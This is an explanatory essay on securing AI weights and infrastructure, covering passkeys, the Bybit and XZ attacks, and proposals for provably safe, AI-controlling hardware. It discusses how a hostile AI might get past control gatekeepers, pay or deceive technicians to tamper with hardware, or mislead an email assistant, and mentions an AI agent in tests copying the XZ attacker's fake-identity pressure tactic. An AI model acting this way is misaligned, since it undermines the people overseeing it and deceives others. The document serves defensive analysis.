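In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author. It defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attackers each should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for an easy target
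- SL3: organised criminals and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those agencies

Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft on SL5 assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and up to a billion dollars. Developers would train and run their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in smaller zones called weight enclaves, each in a single building and running only tested and signed code. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, even if an intruder controlled all the software inside. Larger transfers would go on encrypted disks.

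Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they are sent out. They have not yet set a rate for the limit. If a thief could compress a one-terabyte model 16-fold, the theft would take ten years at about 1,600 bits per second. That rate allows only about 30 words of uncompressed text a second, shared among everyone using the model, though they could send more by compressing it.

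Two parts of the design rely on barriers weaker than an air gap. The network may connect several sites over long distances, and those links depend on encryption. The draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, but leaves open whether even that would stop a powerful state. Training data also have to come in from outside, as the memory stick did at Natanz. Screeners would hold the data in a separate area and check them for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best current methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

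Building all this takes years. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the aim was to make SL5 available to American AI companies within three years, and the draft now sets a target of 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach SL5. Another RAND report applies five security levels to research insights, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

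By May 2025, Anthropic had put "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company expected to lower the limits until it was very difficult for a thief to remove a model before being noticed. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

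These protections were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. The post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security* argues that the protections fall short even of Anthropic's own standard if the attackers work for the cloud companies that host its models. A limit on outgoing data does little to stop someone with physical access to the server from removing a disk.

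## Passkeys and multi-person approval

Even an air-gapped system relies on people to carry disks across the gap, and most employees can sign in to their company's systems from anywhere. An attacker who talks an employee into giving up a password doesn't need a software flaw. A passkey removes part of this risk because the browser, rather than the user, checks which website is asking for the sign-in. Multi-person approval is meant to force the attacker to deceive several people before an action is carried out.

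### How a passkey works

A passkey is a pair of keys for digital signatures, held on a phone, a laptop or a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer). The technical standard is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). When a user registers at bank.example, their device creates a new pair for that site, keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one. Signing in later takes four steps:

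1. The bank's server sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address, asks the user for a touch, fingerprint or PIN, and signs the challenge and the address together.
4. The server uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and address are the right ones.

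Suppose the user follows a link to bank-login.example, a perfect copy of the bank's page. The attacker can fetch a real challenge from the bank and pass it on, but the browser reports the page's address as bank-login.example. The device has no passkey for that address, so it signs nothing. The user could create a new passkey for the fake site, but the bank would reject its signatures.

The six-digit codes that many people use as a second step don't have this protection. An app computes each code from a secret $k$ and the time $t$, whereas a passkey's signature also depends on the address:

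$$\text{code} = f(k,t), \qquad \text{signature} = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\text{challenge}, \text{address}).$$

A code works for anyone who enters it at the bank before it expires, including an attacker who has just received it through a fake page. NIST's sign-in guidelines therefore do not count typed codes as phishing-resistant. They reserve that term for methods that keep usable sign-in data from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

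A passkey is a hard barrier against this kind of theft if the browser reports the address correctly and the attacker doesn't control the site's name or hold a false certificate for it. (Some government identity cards sign details of the encrypted connection, which NIST considers more secure because a false certificate doesn't defeat it.) The attacker must also be unable to forge the passkey's signatures. The sample code in the W3C standard accepts elliptic-curve and RSA signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge.

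Finally, the private key must stay secret. In a hardware security key, it never leaves the device. Many phones instead copy passkeys to the owner's other devices through a cloud service, which makes the cloud account part of the trusted computing base. NIST does not accept passkeys copied this way at its highest security level.

The latest version of the standard also lets a site share one passkey among a list of related domains, according to the trade publication PPC Land. An attacker who takes over any domain on the list could request a sign-in from that domain.

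### The 2022 attacks on Cloudflare and Twilio

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages within a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's sign-in page at cloudflare-okta.com, an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. According to Cloudflare (2022), the fake page also asked for a one-time code and immediately forwarded everything people typed to the attacker, who could have used the code before it expired.

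Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried to sign in with those passwords, but every attempt failed because Cloudflare also required a hardware security key. Cloudflare had allowed only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021.

If each of 76 people independently has a three-in-76 chance of falling for a message, the chance that at least one does is 95%. Most companies would be pleased with that individual rate, which is about one in 25, but training would have to reduce it to about one in 1,500 to bring the chance that anyone falls for the message down to 5%.

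Twilio, a company that sends messages and sign-in codes for other businesses, suffered a very similar attack in the same month. Its staff received texts with links to fake sign-in pages, and some entered their passwords. According to Twilio's incident report, the attackers used the passwords to reach internal tools and then data belonging to 209 of its more than 270,000 customers. They also registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for one-time codes. The damage could have spread further. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* explains that Okta, a sign-in provider, relied partly on Twilio to text codes to its customers' users.

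This is close to a natural experiment, because staff at both companies fell for the same trick and only one company's sign-in kept the attacker out. The comparison is imperfect because Cloudflare had also blocked the fake address on work devices within about three minutes of the first message, and Twilio's incident report does not specify which second factor its staff were using. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits. Its own logs are more direct evidence, because they record an attacker with correct passwords failing to get past the security key check. Twilio afterwards gave security keys to all its employees.

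### Ways around a passkey

People lose phones, so most services offer another way into an account. If a website emails a recovery link to anyone who claims to have lost their passkey, an attacker only has to get into the email account. PPC Land notes that the standard advises sites to register a second device or keep a recovery route for any passkey stored on only one device. A second security key kept in a drawer is safer, because the user can recover the account without convincing anyone of their identity.

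In companies, the recovery route is often a help desk. An attacker can call, claiming to be an employee with a broken phone, and ask for a new password and a new second factor. Clorox, the American bleach maker, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its outsourced help desk had given a hacker an employee's password without checking who was calling. Because these callers can't sign in, staff have to judge them by other means, which gives a persuasive attacker an advantage again. The company can remove the need for that judgement by requiring the employee to appear in person or use a second registered key.

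A site that accepts passkeys may still accept passwords and codes. The attacker can use the fake page to claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password and code instead. The Logjam attack similarly forced web connections to use weak keys. Cloudflare's protection worked because the attacker had no weaker method to fall back on.

Attackers can also wait until the user has signed in and then copy the session cookie, a piece of data that the server gives the browser to identify the session so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every page. With the cookie, they can usually continue the session from another computer without the passkey. They may also be able to add their own passkey to the account, as the attackers added their own devices to the Authy accounts. Sites can limit the damage by keeping sessions short and by asking for the passkey again before any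 change to the account's security settings.

Malware on the user's own computer can act through the open session or alter what the browser displays, without copying anything. A security key that requires a touch prevents malware from signing in while the owner is away, but a key without a screen can't show the owner what they are approving. The fake Cloudflare page was designed to collect passwords and then download a program for controlling the visitor's computer remotely, though none of the employees got as far as the download.

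### AI persuasion

Language models may make such deception more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by AISI, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. These covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first two, AI moved their ratings by about 14 points on average, compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated with an AI. The table shows how much less the debaters and an AI limited to human speed and message length moved them.

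| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top competitive debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| The same class of debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

In the third experiment, professional fundraisers did 5.9 points worse than AI. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

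When slowed down, AI did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its advantage to the amount of information it can deliver. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

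Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading matters less for fraud, because a thief needs the victim to believe a story for only a few minutes.

The study did not test whether AI can deceive employees. Its participants were paid volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds or giving away some pence. An employee who resets a password for a stranger breaks a rule and may lose their job. The employee can also hang up and call back on a known number, and a phone call would remove some of AI's advantage in speed. But a fraudster can impersonate a colleague the employee trusts, which nobody in the study did. The most relevant finding here is that people rarely noticed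 false claims, which casts doubt on any defence that depends on staff sensing a lie. A security key does not depend on this, because persuading an employee does not change the address that the browser reports to the key.

### Approval by several people

Some actions, such as paying a new supplier or releasing software, can't be left to a rule that a browser enforces. A common safeguard is to require approval from $k$ out of $n$ people. Each approver signs the particular action with their own key, so nobody holds a key that is sufficient alone, as someone does when a split secret is reassembled.

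If an attacker tries to deceive all $n$ people, and each falls for it independently with probability $p$, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

If $p = 4\%$, roughly the rate at Cloudflare, an attacker has a 4% chance of success against one approver and a 0.06% chance when any three of five must approve. With three of ten, the chance rises to about 0.6%, because the attacker has more people to choose from. A more persuasive attacker sharply reduces the benefit of requiring several approvers. If $p$ is 30%, an attack on the three-of-five arrangement succeeds 16% of the time.

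The formula is valid only if the attacker has to deceive each person separately. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attacker can alter a screen or document that all five people rely on. The total risk is then just over 1%, about 18 times as high as before. Adding more approvals barely reduces it, just as adding more layers of network defence barely helps when they all share a flaw. Approvers may also trust one another, so the third person to sign may barely look at a request that two colleagues have already approved.

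### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, in what Communications of the ACM describes as possibly the largest such theft ever. Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program carried out a transaction only if at least three authorised people had signed it. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe, before signing.

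Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft. The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and added malicious code to the page. It did nothing unusual for Safe's other customers. When one of Bybit's signers approved a routine transfer, the code:

1. saved a copy of the real transaction;
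2. replaced it with one written by the attackers;
3. sent the replacement to the signer's wallet for signing;
4. put the original back on the page, with the signature for the replacement attached.

The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer and went through the same steps. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. He said afterwards that all the signers had seen the correct address on the page, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

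The replacement called a function named "transfer" that overwrote the record of which program controlled the wallet and put the attackers' own program in its place. The call moved no money, but it let the attackers empty the wallet without further signatures. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reported that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft.

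The signatures were all valid, and the blockchain program did what it was designed to do. A passkey's check of the website address wouldn't have helped, because the signers were on Safe's genuine website. They wrongly assumed that they were signing what the page showed them. Since they all used the same page, ten signers would have been little safer than three.

The signers had one independent source of information, their hardware wallets, which are the small devices that hold the signing keys. The wallets may have displayed the real transaction, but only as long strings of letters and digits. The signers would have had to notice that a field normally set to 0 was set to 1. Even that might not have alarmed them, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January.

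Rivas and colleagues recommend wallets that display transactions in a readable form, and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. This check would have to happen before people sign, since anyone could submit the signed transaction directly to the blockchain. They also suggest a simpler wallet program that can only make transfers. Bybit could have gone further by using a program that sends money only to a short list of Bybit's own addresses. If the program is correct, it would block payments to any other address, even if every signer approved them. Attackers would then have to change the list, and delaying changes by several days would give people time to notice.

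### The XZ Utils backdoor

Unlike the Bybit attackers, who exploited trust in a website, the XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years earning trust personally. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement. Jia Tan went on to send in many other useful improvements.

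In April 2022, other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. The complainers were probably fake identities, since their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. An AI agent in AISI's tests tried the same trick in 2026. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases.

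In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data for the compression tools. On some versions of Linux, it would have let the attacker run commands on a machine through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote access, without signing in. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Fedora, Debian and openSUSE among the systems that distributed the affected versions, though only pre-release editions of Fedora and Debian included them. In late March the engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor while investigating why remote sign-ins had become about half a second slower, a delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

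*XZ Utils backdoor* (Collin, 2024) confirms that Jia Tan had signed the malicious packages. The signatures correctly identified who had made the packages, but they did not show whether the code was safe, which users needed to know.

Reproducible builds remove some of this reliance on one person. Developers set up the build process so that the same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. Several unrelated groups then build the program and compare results, so if one of them has slipped something in, its copy will differ. In this case, TechTarget reported, the script that activated the backdoor was in the download packages but not in the public source code. Comparing the two could have exposed it. But Linux distributors who all started from the same malicious package would have built identical backdoored programs. Release packages also routinely contain extra generated files,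 so one more didn't look suspicious. And an attacker with Jia Tan's access could have put the script in the public source code and hoped that nobody would read it closely.

Requiring a second person to review every change is another partial remedy because, as with other multi-person approval, one person can create several identities. A contributor called Hans Jansen submitted a change in 2023 that prepared the way for the backdoor, returned in 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the new version, and has no other trace online. Reviewers should come from organisations that know them and have no connection with the author. Even honest reviewers would have struggled with the test files, which were unreadable by design. Only a proof that the code meets a good specification would remove the need to trust the author, and hardly any project of this kind has one.

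Projects can also reduce the number of people they have to trust by using less code. OpenSSH didn't need XZ's library, but some Linux distributors had connected OpenSSH to libsystemd, which loaded it. On 29 February 2024, five days after the first malicious release, a developer who knew nothing of the backdoor proposed removing libsystemd's link to the library as part of a general clean-up. The project accepted the change on 5 March, and it would apparently have defeated the attack once distributors adopted it.

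## The proposal to build infrastructure on mathematical proof

In the cases so far, engineers proved facts about a single kernel, protocol or processor design. Some researchers want to extend this approach to machines in general, so that a drone, a laboratory instrument or a data centre would carry out an action only if it came with a proof that it was safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that this is the only way to guarantee control over AI that is more intelligent than people.

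### Hardware that acts only on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the premise that no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is physically impossible. They cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes only 300 lines of Python, so people could easily check the proofs that an untrusted AI supplied with its designs.

They extend this from software to machines in three steps:

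1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do in training.
2. AI rewrites them as ordinary code that carries a proof of its own safety.
3. All makers of powerful hardware adopt a standard under which their machines run only such code.

Secure hardware would also check physical actions against fixed rules, which they call provable contracts. Suppose terrorists wanted to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each demand a proof of safety and refuse to work without one. (If they all used the same proof checker, one bug in it could open all of them.)

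Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that this is the only path. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of inputs must violate it, and a capable attacker may find that sequence.

This is right about a mathematical model of a computer, but a proof can exist even if nobody has found it. Signal's library had no complete proof in September 2026, and when DeepMind's agents wrote one, they found no new flaw in the library. Some proofs may also be too long to find. A gigabyte of memory has $2^{8,000,000,000}$ possible states, which is too many to check one by one. A missing proof is a reason to doubt a system, but it doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

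### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design using the example of a self-driving car. The AI runs on one computer and can only send requests to a second, the controller, which operates the steering and brakes. A small rule module on the controller checks each request against a list of rules and replaces any forbidden request with a safe alternative. Officials sign the rules on an offline computer, using a key that never leaves a USB device. When the controller starts, a security chip checks the signatures on the operating system and the rule module before letting them run.

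The AI in their threat model has "infinite intelligence", knows all the source code and wants a catastrophe. One of their rules limits how far the wheels may turn at a given speed. A simple version would be

$$\delta_{\max} = \arctan\left(\frac{aL}{v^2}\right),$$

where $v$ is the speed, $L$ the distance between the axles and $a$ the greatest sideways acceleration allowed. With $a$ = 3 m/s² and $L$ = 2.7 m, the front wheels may turn 4.6 degrees at 36 km/h but only half a degree at 108 km/h. No request from the AI can get past this limit if the controller works and its speed reading is right. On ice, though, tyres may lose their grip at about 1 m/s², so the car could obey the rule and still skid.

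Wang and colleagues assume that people can write rules that prevent disaster if the controller enforces them, and they leave the quality of the rules to governance experts. But the design makes some rules harder to write, because the module keeps no memory of earlier requests. This makes it easier to verify, but a similar module in a bank, with a limit of £10,000 per transfer, would allow a thousand transfers of that size in a row unless the data it received included the running total.

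The design has to withstand software attacks on hardware, but it assumes that the AI can't attack the hardware physically. Keeping the AI on a separate computer removes the easiest way to hammer the controller's memory, but not every way. In 2018, researchers flipped bits in another machine's memory by sending it traffic over a fast network. The AI could also pay or deceive a technician to get the hardware tampered with, so the assumption depends partly on people.

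The proposal's cryptographic premises are weaker than they look. Wang and colleagues claim that even an infinitely intelligent attacker could break the cryptography only by trying every key. This is false for RSA, one of the three signature methods they suggest, because factoring takes far fewer steps. A large quantum computer could forge signatures made with any of the three. Their proof also assumes that a hash function never gives two inputs the same result, which is impossible when there are more possible inputs than results. A signature actually requires that nobody can find two such inputs. Somebody did find them for the old hash function MD5, and in 2012 researchers discovered that the spying program Flame had used this to pass off its files as signed by Microsoft. Switching to hash-based signatures would deal with the quantum threat, but an attacker with unlimited computing power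 could still forge them.

There is another premise, which I would put first but which the list of assumptions omits: the approved software must have no exploitable bugs.

The XZ attack showed that a signature can identify who approved a program without establishing that the program is safe. The prototype runs on Linux and uses an eBPF program to keep other software away from the steering. AI-assisted searches have found flaws in both Linux and the eBPF verifier, and the formal proof doesn't model the operating system. A version built on seL4 would have a much stronger claim to the guarantee.

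The published tests were mild. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, planned routes across grid maps. Without the module, it succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, the model always succeeded. The controller also blocked altered files from loading, but Wang and colleagues report no attempt to exploit the kernel.

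### Modelling the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, divides a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

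The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an AI proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a robot takes ten steps a second and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability falls to 42% after a day. Keeping it at 99% for a year would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 3 in $10^{11}$. Engineers may reach that for a circuit, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish it for a street full of people.

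Critics therefore doubt that proof can cover the dangers that matter most. Proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence could do to a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called this "wildly past the state of the art". In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple bacterial cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

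Omohundro has replied that the machine doesn't need to determine which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else. That replaces a hopeless theorem about biology with an easy one about comparing strings of letters. But the proof then assumes that the board's judgement is right, and a scientist with a new sequence has to wait for approval.

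The buyer also has to know that the synthesiser on the bench matches the one in the proof, with no altered chip or extra wire. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that erase a device's keys when someone tampers with it, and eventually a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, though nobody has such a proof. They mention Intel's SGX among existing technologies, but researchers defeated it in 2025 with cheap equipment attached to the memory.

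Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for every way a pedestrian might move. An AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need an accurate model, so such models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a model at least makes them explicit.

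The last answer is sound. The second isn't convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, while the defender's model has to cover every plan an attacker might try. The first answer works, but it limits what the system can do. A car that must be safe no matter what pedestrians do may hardly be able to move.

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more radical doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. So far, known physics that designers failed to account for has caused more trouble, as in the Rowhammer attack.

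### AI agents and existing software

A cipher's security proof rests on a named assumption, such as the hardness of learning with errors, which outsiders can try to refute. Nobody has a comparable assumption about a language model that would imply it never leaks a confidential file. An assumption such as "the model resists manipulation" is too vague to prove or refute.

Designers can avoid this problem by making the assumption about a gatekeeper outside the model. For example, if an email assistant reads both confidential files and messages from strangers, a gatekeeper could block all outgoing mail once the assistant has opened a confidential file. The rule is precise and holds even if a stranger's message has completely misled the model. However, it also blocks legitimate mail, such as a contract the assistant needs to send to a customer.

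Preventing harm to other people's computers is harder to specify. An agent might send a series of ordinary-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database. A specification that ruled this out in general would have to describe every server the agent can reach. A list of permitted addresses is easier to enforce and would have stopped most of the incidents in AISI's tests. However, it can't make the permitted servers safe.

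The amount of existing code is another obstacle. At seL4's ratio of 27 lines of proof per line of code, Linux would need about 1.1 billion lines of proof. That is roughly 166 times as much as DeepMind's agents wrote about Signal in four weeks, so writing that much no longer looks impossible. But old code rarely has a specification, and other programs may depend on behaviour that its authors never intended. It is more realistic to prove simple properties such as memory safety for a lot of code and save detailed specifications for small, critical parts. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI translate C into Rust with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one, though the new program would then keep the old one's logic errors.

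### The cost of rigid rules

A machine that runs only proved code cannot install an urgent repair until somebody has proved it. If a rule is wrong, every machine enforces it. Tegmark and Omohundro would put the procedure for changing rules, such as a vote, into secure hardware as well, but whoever controlled that procedure would have great power over everyone's equipment. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately set off the tamper sensors to make a device destroy its keys.

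Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but thinks they would be uncompetitive as a substitute for general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They think neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, and that ordinary code could run what they have learned just as well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes converting what networks learn into code in its research agenda. Its example suggests that this has limits, since a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. The leading AI models of 2026 are still neural networks. Keeping the network and proving only the gatekeeper is the more practical version of the proposal because it avoids the conversion.

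### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of safety. They often cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. Rice showed that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

To see why, suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the property "never opens the vault". Take any program $M$ that can't reach the vault, and write this one:

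```
run M
open the vault
```

The new program is safe exactly when $M$ never finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

The theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A proof checker's task is easier because it may reject a safe program that comes without a valid proof. Let $M$ search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. The program above is then safe only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true, which nobody has proved. A machine that runs only programs proven safe would reject it, and a programmer who wants the vault to stay shut can delete the second line.

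Programmers who intend to prove their code correct avoid such puzzles. They use loops with a fixed limit, keep the parts small and write down why each part works. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about useful programs, since seL4 has one.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues from incompleteness and incomputability that complete control of AI is unattainable. Her definition of complete control includes being able to predict everything an AI does, which containment doesn't require. For example, seL4's integrity theorem limits what a hijacked camera program can change, and nobody has to predict what the program will try.

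### An incompleteness result from 2026

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches for a different limit. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$, a record of an AI's situation and its response, complies with a safety policy. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system and all sufficiently large $n$, the system can't prove any statement of the form

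$$P(x) \text{ and } K(x) > n.$$

Suppose the system could prove that some particular $x$ needs a program of more than a million bits to produce it. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and output the $x$ it mentions. If that program were 100,000 bits long, it would produce an $x$ that supposedly needs more than a million, so the system would have proved something false.

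The argument is valid, but the obstacle is the second half of the statement, which claims high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proof systems can't prove complexity above some limit, whatever else the statement contains. This doesn't prevent a proof of $P(x)$ alone. For example, if a car's record contains a million random speeds, none above 50 km/h, a simple program can confirm that the car kept to the limit by reading each number, however complex the record is.

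Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all safe cases above a given complexity. That doesn't follow from the theorem, and it is false for any policy that a program can check directly. The paper recommends attaching a proof to each case instead, but if the theorem prevented certification within a proof system, it would prevent those proofs too.

### Whether defenders can run out of flaws

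Most software will have no proof for years, so its safety depends on whether defenders can find its flaws before attackers do. Optimists argue that a program has a finite number of flaws and that AI lets its developers remove them first.

Mozilla's experience with Firefox is the best-known evidence for this. In early 2026, an Anthropic model found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. In April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 more, found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it expected defenders to eventually be able to find them all.

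In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

None of this shows how many flaws remain. If two independent searches found 200 and 150 flaws, with 100 in common, the usual estimate of the total would be 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. Together the searches would have found 250 of these, leaving 50 undiscovered. But if the searches use similar models, they tend to miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A newer model may find flaws that the defender's model missed, and attackers can use the newer model too.

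Programs also keep changing. Suppose developers add ten exploitable flaws a month, finding each takes two months on average, and users take another month to install the fix. At any time, about 10 × 3 = 30 flaws are open to attack. If AI found every flaw on the day of release, ten would still be open, because users would still take a month to install the fixes. If AI instead caught 90% of flaws before release, and the rest took as long to find and fix as before, three would be open.

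This suggests the optimists may be right about a browser with a large security team and automatic updates. They are less likely to be right about an old factory controller that nobody patches, where every flaw that AI finds and publishes helps attackers more than the owner. Fixing code also does little about design flaws, such as a help desk that resets passwords for strangers. With memory-safe languages and processors, defenders largely avoid this race to find and fix memory errors.

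Security specialists see formal verification as useful but not as the first priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible work on AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth of the ten most important areas, and it wasn't among the six they considered most cost-effective. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, and hardware enclaves came fourth, despite their record. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could profit from the recommendation on formal verification. That recommendation is much narrower than Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, since it concerns provable ways to block specific dangerous actions, such as an AI sending out data without permission.
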